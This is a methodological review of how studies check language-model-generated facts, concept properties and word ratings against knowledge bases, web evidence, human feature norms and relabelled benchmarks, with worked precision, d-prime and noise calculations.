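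The way the researchers combined the answers made more difference. The average of the ten ratings matched the experts better than the median or the most common answer did. An average assumes equal steps between the levels, and nobody knows whether "somewhat" lies halfway between "not at all" and "absolutely". But unlike a majority vote, an average distinguishes a statement that six of ten workers call true from one that all ten call true.

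The American workers in the study were more consistent when judging the politics they knew, but this did not bring them closer to the experts. Their ratings of the same statements on different scales correlated at about 0.55 to 0.6 for American politicians and 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian ones. Their ratings matched expert verdicts better for the Australian politicians, however. This may be because the Australian experts used three categories and the American ones six, since merging the American categories improved the match considerably.

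## Studies that score generated facts against a human-made knowledge base

Crowd workers can say whether running requires shoes, but few know when a small museum opened. To check facts like the opening date, researchers often compare a model's triples with an existing human-made knowledge base, usually Wikidata. A program can do this for millions of triples at little cost. However, the method is less reliable because human-made knowledge bases omit many true facts and contain some false ones.

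### Precision, recall and missing facts

Besides precision, researchers report *recall*, the share of all correct facts that the model produced. Nobody has a complete list of correct facts, so they measure both against the reference data.

Suppose a subject has 100 true facts, and the reference contains 60 of them and nothing false. A model writes 80 triples, of which 70 are true, and 45 of the true ones are in the reference.

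| | Against the reference | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45/80 = 56% | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Recall | 45/60 = 75% | 70/100 = 70% |

Matching counts 35 triples as errors, but 25 of them are true facts that the reference lacks. Measured recall is a little too high, because the model found 75% of the facts in the reference but only 62.5% (25 of 40) of the true facts missing from it. Such overestimates are probably common, since volunteers and models both know more about famous subjects.

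Treating every absent fact as false is called the *closed-world assumption*. Under the *open-world assumption*, an absent fact is unknown, so the same data show only that precision is between 56% (if all 35 unmatched triples are false) and 100% (if all are true). Checking the unmatched triples by hand would determine the precision with less than half the work of checking all 80. For a large knowledge base, a random sample of the unmatched triples is enough to estimate it.

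Whether to count a generated fact as wrong when it isn't in the reference also depends on the relation. A person has only one date of birth, so if the reference gives 1890 and the model gives 1891, at least one of them is wrong. But if the reference lists two of a person's books and the model names a third, the reference may just be incomplete. A table of feature norms may also lack a true property because nobody happened to list it.

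The closed-world assumption can also make a less accurate model score higher. Suppose a second model writes 60 triples, of which 48 are true, and all 48 are in the reference. Its measured precision and true precision are both 80%. The first model's measured precision is only 56%, although its true precision is 87.5%. The second model scores higher because all its true triples repeat what volunteers have already written down, which is of little use to anyone who wants to extend the knowledge base.

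### Why a triple fails to match

*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the closed-world approach, comparing a model's facts about 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 with Wikidata and with DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of values that match neither. This rate was 40.4% for citizenship and 89.6% for the people who had influenced each philosopher.

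The second figure is weak evidence of how many of the influences were false. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) looked up 76 model-written facts in Wikidata, nine of them about who influenced whom. None of the nine matched, which the paper attributes to gaps in Wikidata. Even citizenship is hard to check for this period, because some of the philosophers lived in states that no longer exist, and a model could name the modern country instead.

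At first, only 36 of the 76 facts matched Wikidata. Another 26 failed because the program had looked up the wrong entry. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, so Shakespeare's authorship appeared to be wrong. Manual inspection showed that 24 of these 26 were correct. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of 60 out of 62, or 96.8%, but this leaves out 14 facts that Wikidata could not settle. If all 14 were false, accuracy would be 79%. The researchers checked the models' output by hand and found over 99% of it correct, so the higher figure is probably closer to the true accuracy.

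Some human-made references are incomplete by design. *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about Mohammad Firouzi, an Iranian musician born in Tehran in 1958. The model extracted five facts: he is human, is a musician, is an Iranian citizen, comes from Tehran and was born in 1958. The official annotation includes only his birthplace and nationality, so the model's precision on this sentence is 40%, even though the sentence supports all five facts.

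The knowledge base can also contain errors. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, drew 557 test questions from Wikidata and used its values as the correct answers. If one of those values is wrong, a model that gives the true answer loses a point, and a model that has memorised Wikidata's error gains one. Li dropped questions that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may have removed some of these errors. But this filter would keep a faulty question if every model gave the true answer, because they would all be marked wrong.

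### A blinded review of 120 triples

Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, provide some evidence of how much matching can understate quality. They had GPT-5 extract triples from 100 human-annotated scientific documents. They built one graph directly from these triples and another after GPT-5 agents had approved, rejected or revised each one. Precision against the human annotations, allowing for some differences in wording, was 11.9% for the unreviewed graph and 24.0% for the reviewed one.

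Two annotators then judged 120 triples without knowing which graph each came from. They could use only the source text, not their own knowledge, and a third person settled disagreements. In 85% of cases, the two annotators agreed on whether the text supported the triple.

| Where the triple appeared | Triples | Supported at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed graph only | 40 | 85.0% |
| Unreviewed graph only | 40 | 62.5% |
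| Both graphs | 20 | 85.0% |
| Revised by the agents | 20 | 100.0% |

In every group from the reviewed graph, the text fully or partly supported at least 85% of the triples, but only 24% of the graph matched the benchmark. So even if all the matching triples were among the supported ones, about 61% of the graph had some support in the text and still counted as an error. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and "partly" supported is a broad category. Some of these triples probably failed to match because of their wording rather than because the annotators had left the fact out.

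Matching still ranked the two graphs correctly. The text supported triples found only in the reviewed graph more often than those found only in the unreviewed graph, by 22.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 19. The review also found that the text did not support 37.5% of the triples found only in the unreviewed graph, so researchers cannot assume that unmatched triples are true.

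Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* that a text has no single correct graph, so they had GPT-4.1 score triples from 0 to 5 instead of comparing them with a reference. Its scores for 249 triples exactly matched those of five experts 81% of the time. However, most of the graphs scored about 4 or higher, which makes high agreement easy to reach.

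### GPTKB and the switch to web evidence

Matching is least useful when a model writes about subjects that the reference does not cover. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, faced this problem with GPTKB, a knowledge base written entirely by GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model for everything it knew about the engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples. They then asked about each person, place or other named thing in its answers, and continued this way for ten rounds. This produced 101 million triples.

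To check a triple, they searched the web for its subject and object together and gave the first five snippets to another model, Llama 3.1, which had to decide from the snippets alone whether they supported the triple. It rated 31% of 1,000 triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Precision is 31% if "plausible" counts as wrong and 92% if right, so web evidence did not remove the problem of unknown facts.

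*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 and obtained 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. Only 43% of the subjects were in Wikidata, so strict matching would have counted every triple about the other 57% as wrong. The table compares this version with the first and with the knowledge base of 38 million triples that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1 in 2026. The intervals account only for sampling error.

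| Source model | Who judged | Triples judged | True, with 95% interval | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Language model | 1,000 | 31% (28–34%) | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Language model | 1,000 | 75.5% (73–78%) | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Person | 100 | 75% (66–82%) | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 (2026) | Person | 200 | 94.5% (90–97%) | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 (2026) | Language model | 1,000 | 92.8% (91–94%) | 0.5% |

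The two checks of GPT-4.1's triples found nearly the same share to be true, but the close match is partly luck, because the manual figure could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. For the same reason, the difference between the shares found false, 19.5% and 14%, could be chance. The manual check left 11% of the triples undecided, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the GPT-4.1 knowledge base more closely in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. In later rounds of questioning, fewer of the subjects were in Wikidata, but the triples were about as accurate as before, so a subject's absence from Wikidata was a poor sign that its triples were false.

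They also checked triples by hand until they had found 50 that they could not verify. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, one triple named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented a different Ohio district long ago. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The last nine had odd relations, such as a television series whose "method" was its number in a film database. The researchers' software had probably caused these by merging relations that looked similar, so GPT-4.1 may not have been responsible for up to 18% of the failures.

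### Why 75% and 94% are not comparable

Accuracy appears to have risen by 17 to 20 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Some of that rise may be real, but the method of checking also changed.

In 2025 the automated check used a fixed search for the subject and object. In 2026 the judge could write its own search queries and saw a short description of the subject. The description helps when a name is ambiguous, since "Munich" can be a city or a film. But Hu and colleagues warn that the descriptions, which GPT-5.1 wrote, could bias the judge.

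Hu and colleagues also tried three judges on what they call the "bare task", apparently without the descriptions, and the share of triples rated true fell to between 76% and 84%. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed searches much like those of 2025, rated 79.9% true and 19.9% false. These figures are close to the 75.5% and 19.5% for GPT-4.1, so most of the apparent improvement may come from the new method.

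In the same test, the "false" rate depended heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated only 1.7% and 1.4% of triples false. They rated many more "plausible", a category Llama did not use.

The human figures have a similar problem. While choosing a model, Hu and colleagues judged a separate sample of GPT-5.1's triples by hand, without descriptions, and found 83.5% true, compared with 94.5% in the final check. One of the paper's authors did the final check. The second author found 90% true and gave the same label to 90 of the 100 triples they both rated.

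About 63% of the subjects in the 2026 knowledge base are also in Wikidata, compared with 43% in the 2025 one, so the newer one may contain more well-known and easily checked facts. To find out how much the models themselves improved, researchers would need to mix triples from both knowledge bases and have the same judges check them using the same searches and background information.

### What the web does not hold

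A rater who checks a triple against documents judges whether the documents support it rather than whether it is true. The rater's own knowledge therefore matters less, but the result depends on which documents the search finds.

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and split a sample of the articles into single claims. A judge model compared each claim with Wikipedia or selected websites. In a random sample from GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. The share of true claims could therefore be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, even if the judge made no mistakes.

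As the articles moved away from the starting subject, supported claims fell from 94% to 56% and undecided ones rose from 4% to 43%, while contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence just does not cover the model's knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because there is usually no page to contradict an invented detail about a little-known person. The rate of contradicted claims would therefore stay low even if the model were making up a great deal. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

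A wider search can settle some of these claims. For an article about an annual conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided, but other websites supported five of those six. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) estimated how much a limited search misses. Giordano and Razniewski gathered up to 20 web documents on each of 10,000 subjects, and found that 20 documents held only 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. They still count an undecided triple against a model's precision, which again makes the closed-world assumption, but with a much larger reference.

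They also tested the check itself, which other researchers could easily copy. When they gave their judge model facts extracted from the Wikipedia articles, it found support for 91.5%. When they swapped in objects from other subjects, so that nearly all the triples were false, it found support for 2.2%. If these rates held for the models' own triples, a measured precision m would correspond to a corrected value of

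(m − 0.022) / (0.915 − 0.022)

The correction would raise a measured 70% to about 76%, which is probably too high, because a random wrong object is easier to spot than a near miss like McKinley's district. The judge also agreed with people on only 80% of 200 test items.

Recall also measures only what a model happened to write. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) calls extracted knowledge a lower bound on what a model holds. In 100 runs of a prompt about Vannevar Bush for the first GPTKB, about half of the answers averaged 21 triples and about a third averaged 38, so the model's recall for the same man could nearly double from one run to the next.

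### What the web repeats wrongly

Evidence can also support a false triple. Many web pages falsely state that red enrages bulls, and a search for "bull" and "red" will find them. If the snippets all repeat the myth, a rater who follows the instructions has to mark the triple as supported. Saeed and Razniewski search only for the subject's name, so that the generated claim cannot influence which evidence is found. This should find fewer pages that merely repeat the claim, but it will also miss some that confirm a true one.

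If one page debunks the myth and others repeat it, the result depends on the rules for conflicting evidence. Giordano and Razniewski tell their judge to treat such a triple as undecided. This keeps the myth from counting as correct, but it also leaves a true fact undecided if one unreliable page disputes it.

Language models learn largely from the web, so a model and the web evidence used to check it can share a mistake, much as raters from one pool can. Counting the pages that support a fact does not help if they were copied from one another. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a medical knowledge graph from research abstracts and raised a triple's confidence score each time another abstract repeated it. In their example, a triple with a score of 0.7 appears again with a score of 0.9, and the combined score is 0.97. This matches 1 − (0.3 × 0.1), the result of assuming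 that the two sources err independently. If the second abstract merely cites the first, the increase is unjustified.

Two experts checked 2,767 of the extracted triples against the abstracts, and each rated more than 86% correct or likely correct. The experts judged whether the software had extracted the abstracts' claims accurately, so a triple could pass even if later research had overturned the study it came from. To catch such errors, raters would also need to see later studies and check whether the sources that agree had reached their findings independently.

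## Studies that compare generated concept descriptions with human norms

Few web pages mention that a cello has a long neck, because anyone who has seen a cello knows it. Researchers therefore check what models write about everyday concepts against *feature norms*, which are tables of the properties that people list or confirm for such concepts. Each row is a concept, each column is a property, and a cell holds 1 if people gave that property for that concept and 0 otherwise. Two concepts count as similar if their rows share many 1s, as the rows for lions and tigers do. Psychologists have collected feature norms since the 1970s to study how people organise knowledge and how some brain diseases damage it.

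### What people list and what they confirm

People know more about a concept than they list when describing it. Most people who describe a giraffe or a swan mention its long neck, but few mention one for anything else. When asked, though, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks, as Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. In *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023) note that people seldom list "can breathe" or "has DNA" for a tiger, although these properties connect tigers to all other animals. Treating a 0 in a table of listed properties as "false" would therefore make the closed-world assumption again.

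Some researchers add a *verification* step, in which people judge every property for every concept. With 800 concepts and 8,000 properties, this requires 6.4 million judgments. Earlier studies therefore covered small tables of concepts and properties, or only related pairs, such as animals with animal properties. Researchers can use language models to fill in the rest.

### GPT-3's norms for 1,854 objects

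In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, the first large attempt to have a model list properties, Hansen and Hebart (2022) asked GPT-3 questions such as "What are the properties of a chair?" for 1,854 objects. Before each question, they showed it three similar questions with answers from a human-made table called the McRae norms. They repeated the process 30 times with different examples, much as psychologists pool lists from many people. After they removed properties that GPT-3 had rarely repeated, about 67 per object remained, compared with 13 per concept in the McRae norms and 36 in CSLB, another human-made table.

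Hansen and Hebart tested whether objects with many properties in common were also objects that people find similar. They did not have people check whether the properties were true. Across the 317 objects that appear in all three tables, the correlation between property overlap and human similarity scores was 0.62 for GPT-3, 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae. The GPT-3 and CSLB tables also explained largely the same part of the variance in the human scores.

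This is a good result for a table that took so little human work, but Hansen and Hebart warn that GPT-3 may have imitated the way people answered in the examples. The McRae norms date from 2005, so they may also have been in GPT-3's training data. A table can also predict similarity well and still contain plain mistakes. Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023) report in *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* that GPT-3 answered that alligators are not green and that they can suck up dust.

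### Building the NOVA norms

For the NOVA norms (Norms Optimized Via AI), Suresh and colleagues had people list properties and models verify them. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers listed properties for 786 concrete nouns. Each worker saw at most 75 nouns, so on average no more than five people described each concept. A program merged phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", which reduced about 25,000 properties to 20,000. The researchers kept a random sample of 8,200.

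Another 556 workers then judged whether properties were true of concepts. The software drew concept-property pairs at random, so a worker might be asked whether an alligator has legs, ears or wheels. Workers made about 110 judgements in five to eight minutes, or one every three or four seconds. The instructions told them to accept anything that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog. They could skip unfamiliar concepts and nonsensical properties, which the software replaced, so the results describe familiar material. At least five judgements were collected for each of 10,545 pairs, about 0.16% of the table.

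The researchers used these judgements to choose models for the other cells. GPT-4o did best on its own, but asking it 6.4 million questions would have cost too much. They therefore had Flan-T5, a free model from Google, answer first. It marked 534,010 of 6,436,554 cells true, and GPT-4o then checked those. A cell became 1 only if both models marked it true. The average concept went from about 20 properties to about 700, and the share of properties that belonged to a single concept fell from 78% in the original table to 5% in the new one.

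These figures are hard to reconcile. The 534,010 cells and the roughly 16,000 that people had already filled come to 700 per concept before GPT-4o rejects any. But the researchers added GPT-4o because Flan-T5 answered "true" too often. Either GPT-4o rejected very few cells, or one of the published numbers comes from a different stage of the work.

### Scoring models on unanimous pairs

Workers disagreed on about 40% of the 10,545 pairs. Suresh and colleagues dropped these pairs, reasoning that either answer would agree with some worker, and scored the models on the 6,122 pairs where every worker had given the same answer. This is reasonable for choosing between models, but the models then filled in the whole table. If 40% of its cells are equally open to dispute, nobody has measured the quality of the 1s and 0s in about 2.6 million cells.

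How much this matters depends on why the workers disagreed. If each worker pressed the wrong key one time in ten, five workers would split on 41% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁵) even if they all held the same opinions. Dropping those pairs would do little harm, since slips can happen on any pair. But if workers disagreed because the questions were hard, dropping the split pairs left the easy ones in the test. The vote counts would help distinguish slips from real disagreement. Random slips at that rate would make about 80% of the splits four to one, while real disagreement would produce more three-to-two splits.

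The score was *d-prime*, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. The *hit rate* is the share of true pairs that the model calls true, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of false pairs that it calls true. Then

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A model that guesses has equal rates and a d-prime of 0. One with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d-prime of 3.29. A model that says "true" more readily raises both rates, so d-prime can stay the same while its tendency to say yes changes. The combination of models behind NOVA scored above 3.

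A model can score higher when it is tested only on items that human raters judged unanimously. In 2023, Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers tested Flan-T5 on the Leuven norms, for which four people had verified properties of 129 animals and 166 artefacts, such as tools. For animals, Flan-T5 affirmed 70% of the animal-property pairs that all four raters had confirmed and 13% of those that none had, which gives a d-prime of 1.65. If the same answers are scored on all pairs, counting those with at least three votes as true and the rest as false, the rates are 67% and 17%, and d-prime falls to 1.39. For artefacts, it falls from 2.52 to 2.02.

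Human raters can also be wrong when they all agree. All four raters in the 2023 paper said that a rooster lays eggs, and the paper lists Flan-T5's denial of this among the model's clear failures. Roosters are male, so the model was right. It did fail on other pairs. For example, it denied that a horse has eyes.

### Why a high d-prime can hide many false properties

Most random pairs of a concept and a property are false, so a model with a low false-alarm rate can still accept many false pairs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs are true. A model with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate accepts, on average, 47.5 of the true pairs and 47.5 of the 950 false ones. Half of the pairs it accepts are therefore false, even though its d-prime is high, at 3.29.

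In NOVA, the models marked about 8.5% of cells true (700 of 8,200). The table shows three models that would each mark this many cells true and have a d-prime of 3.29.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of all pairs that are true | Share of marked properties that are true | False properties per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 3.9% | 43% | about 400 |
| 2% | 89% | 7.5% | 78% | about 150 |
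| 1% | 83% | 9.1% | 89% | about 75 |

Suresh and colleagues accept that false positives may explain some of the growth from 20 to 700 properties, but they take the d-prime above 3 as a sign that the models separate true properties from false ones well. A d-prime that high is compatible with anything from a mostly correct table to one that is more than half wrong, though their own data could narrow the range. If the models marked 8.5% of the 10,545 human-judged pairs as true, people have already judged about 900 of the marked pairs. The share of these, including disputed pairs, that a majority confirmed would give NOVA's precision to within about three percentage points.

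The main claim about human knowledge would hold even for the worst row of the table, because a concept with 300 true properties still has 15 times as many as people listed for it.

### What the similarity test proves

The researchers then tested NOVA against people's sense of similarity. Thirty-one students answered 1,424 questions, or triplets, by choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a target word. Suresh and colleagues had picked triplets on which NOVA differed strongly from the original table of listed properties. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the original table. The majority of students agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets.

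This is strong evidence that the models added real information about similarity. Selecting cases where the tables disagreed did not determine which table would do better, and NOVA should have done worse if the models had filled cells at random.

NOVA's 86.2% accuracy and 72-point lead apply only to triplets chosen for large differences between the two tables, not to similarity questions in general. If the tables agreed on 90% of randomly chosen triplets and NOVA matched the students on 86.2% of the others, its overall lead would be about seven points. FastText, a standard tool that represents words by the contexts they appear in, matched the students on 60.4% of the same triplets. That comparison is less fair to FastText, because choosing large differences between the tables tends to select triplets on which NOVA clearly favors one answer, while FastText may have been close to a tie on many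 of them.

The listed table was also a weak baseline. Few people had described each concept, and the researchers had discarded more than half of the properties at random, so an accordion and a flute, for example, may have shared no remaining properties. NOVA also differs from that table in two ways, because it uses verification instead of listing and models instead of people. A table that people had fully verified might have done just as well as NOVA.

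The 2023 study comes closer to separating the two. It compared the Leuven table, verified by people, with a table verified by Flan-T5, and did not restrict the triplets to disagreements. The human-verified table predicted people's choices better when both options were close to the target, and Flan-T5's did better when both were distant. They did equally well when one option was much closer than the other. The Leuven raters had never judged animal properties for artefacts or artefact properties for animals, which put their table at a disadvantage on some distant options. But Flan-T5's table also did better when the target and both options were all animals or all artefacts, which the missing judgements cannot explain. A combination of the two tables did as well as the better one in each case, which supports using models alongside people.

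None of these tests shows that the individual properties are true. Suppose that each concept has 350 true properties, and that two similar concepts share 200 of them while two dissimilar ones share 50. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is then the number shared divided by 350, which gives 0.57 and 0.14. Now add 350 false properties to each concept, drawn at random from the rest of the 8,200. The scores become about 0.33 and 0.13. Half of the listed properties are now false, but the similar pair still scores higher. Some errors could even improve the match with human judgments. If a model wrongly gave every bird the same property, birds would look more alike, as people expect them to.

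### Character traits and a gap that rater noise cannot explain

When a model and people differ, noise in the human ratings could often explain the difference. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) could rule this out in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* because they had 77 million ratings. Volunteers had rated some 2,000 fictional characters, from stories they said they knew, on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Geng and colleagues averaged the ratings and calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across characters (kind characters, for example, also tend to be forgiving).

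Geng and colleagues used a model's internal activity, rather than ratings, to measure how it relates traits. They had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, react to everyday situations as a character with a given trait and as one with the opposite trait, then took the difference in internal activity between the two roles. They counted two traits as related in the model if their differences were similar. Across the 73,920 pairs of 385 traits, the human and model relations correlated at 0.765.

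When Geng and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two halves, the trait relations from the two halves correlated at 0.998. The reliability ceiling is therefore almost exactly 1, and correcting for rater noise would raise 0.765 only to 0.766. The halves agree so closely because each relation draws on about 2,000 characters, and errors about single characters largely cancel out. The ratings of all the characters on a single trait were less stable, at 0.865 on average, but even that would put the ceiling at 0.93.

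A second check also suggests that noise was not lowering the correlation. If it were, using only averages of many ratings should have raised the correlation. When Geng and colleagues increased the minimum from five ratings to 20 for each character and trait, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.765 to 0.758.

Measurement clearly accounts for part of the gap. On 220 traits, the correlation was 0.635 when the prompt named only the trait, and 0.775 when it also named a character. The second figure reflects some human help, because Geng and colleagues chose the characters whom volunteers had rated highest or lowest on each trait. The model's own measurements were also noisy. When different characters represented the same trait, the resulting differences in activity typically correlated at about 0.6. The study used only one model, so it is unclear how much of the gap is a real difference in how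 people and models relate traits. Some of it probably is, although the match was worst for scales such as "Coke" to "Pepsi", on which the volunteers themselves tended to place characters near the middle.

### Word ratings and memorised norms

Psychologists also collect norms for single qualities of words, such as familiarity or concreteness, and use them to choose words for experiments. A model can produce such ratings for a whole dictionary. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate the concreteness of 62,889 expressions from 1 to 5. They then averaged the possible ratings for each expression, weighting each rating by the probability the model gave it. For "shoot a film", GPT-4o gave 4 a probability of 0.646 and 3 a probability of 0.346, and the weighted average was 3.66.

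These ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.81. Martínez and colleagues call this close to the maximum, but they compare it with the reliability of the human ratings, 0.84, rather than with the highest correlation that this reliability allows, 0.92. For 486 common idioms the correlation was only 0.56, partly because nearly all of them are abstract, which leaves little variation to predict.

Results for familiarity are similar. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.8 for English words in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, and 0.9 after training the model further on some of the human ratings. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and found much lower correlations for how strongly people associate words with taste, smell or touch. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o rated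 it 4.49, but Google's Gemma 2 rated it 0.01. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* that GPT-4o-mini's concreteness ratings for German words were no better than the best estimates from word vectors, an earlier technique.

A model can also be very consistent and still disagree with people. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife". When GPT-3.5 rated the familiarity of Italian metaphors twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 with each other but at 0.20 with human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings of the same metaphors correlated with human ratings at 0.65. In one experiment, its familiarity ratings were almost as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people responded to metaphors.

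Model ratings that correlate highly with human ratings can still distort some analyses. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and some models exaggerate this relationship, according to Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* A psychologist who used such ratings to test a theory of word learning could overestimate the effect.

A more basic doubt about all these correlations is that many human norms are online, so a model may have seen them in training and be repeating them. It could then match people on words with published norms but fail on new words, which are the ones researchers need it for. In a parallel case, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had memorised widely used personality questionnaires, with stronger signs in larger models of the same family.

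Conde and colleagues suggest three ways to check whether a model has memorised word norms. Researchers can search the training data, if the developer has published it. They can also run tests that detect memorised text, although these miss some cases. The most convincing option is to compare the model's output with human ratings that did not exist when the model was trained.

Martínez and colleagues did this for two other qualities. They collected new ratings of 96 expressions for valence (how positive an expression is) and of another 96 for arousal (how exciting it is). GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the new ones at 0.95 and 0.92. Nobody had published such ratings for these expressions, so GPT-4o cannot have memorised them. But the correlations are higher than they would be for ordinary expressions, because the researchers chose equal numbers from every part of GPT-4o's scale, and a wide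 spread raises a correlation. If the correlation in a random sample were 0.80, doubling the spread of the model's ratings would raise it to about 0.94. The researchers also used only expressions GPT-4o had rated as very familiar.

The metaphors provide a second check on whether the models relied on having seen the human ratings, because ratings for 364 of the 687 metaphors were not online before the models' training ended. The highest correlations in that study, 0.69 to 0.79 for how comprehensible a metaphor is, came from one of these unpublished sets. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.77 on four groups of Italian metaphors with unpublished ratings, and at 0.56 and 0.71 on two groups of English metaphors with published ratings. The groups also differ in language and content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publication, but it shows no sign that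 GPT-4o depended on having seen the ratings.

Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why models predict word ratings well, though it may still inflate results on the best-known norms. Among the concept studies, Hansen and Hebart's is more vulnerable to this problem because it relied on published tables, whereas the models behind NOVA were tested against judgements that the researchers had newly collected. New ratings are also fairly quick to collect. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can rate about 1,000 words an hour, so 12 people could each rate 2,000 new words in a total of 24 hours' work.

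## Studies that label the human reference data again

Researchers who score a model against human reference data usually accept the human labels without checking them. Most commonsense benchmarks (fixed sets of test items for comparing models) come with one "correct" label per item and no record of how many annotators chose it. So some researchers have had new people label the same items, to see how often they agree and whether models' scores change.

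### A noise audit of two benchmarks

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had human reference data labelled again in two settings. In the laboratory, six annotators labelled 2,379 prompts from TG-CSR, a benchmark about a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning. All six belonged to the organisations running the experiment, and three were researchers on the study.

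In *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023), six annotators saw nearly every item in two formats. In one, they rated how well an answer fitted a question, such as "1 hour" for how long it takes to set up a small tent. The ratings ran from 1 (bad fit) through 2 (not sure) to 4 (very good fit). In the other, they marked a sentence true or false, such as "It takes 1 hour to set up a small tent." *TG-CSR* counted ratings of 3 and 4 as yes and the other two as no, and took the most common label as the correct answer. It gives no rule for three-to-three ties, which can easily occur with six annotators.

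For the second setting, 244 Mechanical Turk workers gave 10,000 labels to 2,000 sentences, five per sentence. The sentences came from ComVE, a benchmark of about 12,000 items introduced in *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020). In ComVE, sentences come in pairs, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and the task is to choose the one that makes more sense. Kejriwal and colleagues showed workers one sentence at a time and asked whether it was plausible.

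They took their measures from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein about inconsistent human judgements, such as judges giving different sentences for similar crimes. The labels form a table of 1s and 0s with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt. Each range below covers the four TG-CSR situations, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Rated answers | True/false |
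|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | SD of the annotators' average labels | 0.035–0.162 | 0.020–0.051 |
| Pattern noise, original | SD of the prompts' average labels | 0.380–0.403 | 0.397–0.414 |
| Pattern noise, modified | SD of the prompts' own SDs | 0.224–0.234 | 0.222–0.229 |
| System noise, original | SD of all the labels | 0.457–0.488 | 0.467–0.487 |
| Residual | system² − level² − pattern² (original versions) | 0.047–0.073 | 0.060–0.069 |
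| System noise, modified | √(level² + modified pattern² + residual) | 0.337–0.361 | 0.332–0.349 |

Level noise measures how much annotators differ in how often they say yes. It was low, and lower for true/false sentences than for rated answers in three of the four situations. The largest drop, from 0.162 to 0.051, was for bad weather. One possible reason is that "not sure" counted as no, which would make an annotator who often chose it look strict. With only six annotators, one person could account for most of the difference.

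In the crowd, level noise fell below 0.05 when Kejriwal and colleagues kept only workers who had labelled many sentences. Chance alone could explain this decline, so it does not show that experienced workers have more similar standards. Each worker saw different sentences, about half of them written to be implausible. Even if all workers had identical standards, their averages would vary by about 0.16 over 10 sentences and about 0.05 over 100.

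### The changed definition of pattern noise

Kejriwal and colleagues changed the definition of pattern noise because they wanted a measure that is zero when everyone agrees. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, the original measure is 0.49, even though there is no disagreement. The original measure mostly reflects the mix of plausible and implausible sentences in the benchmark.

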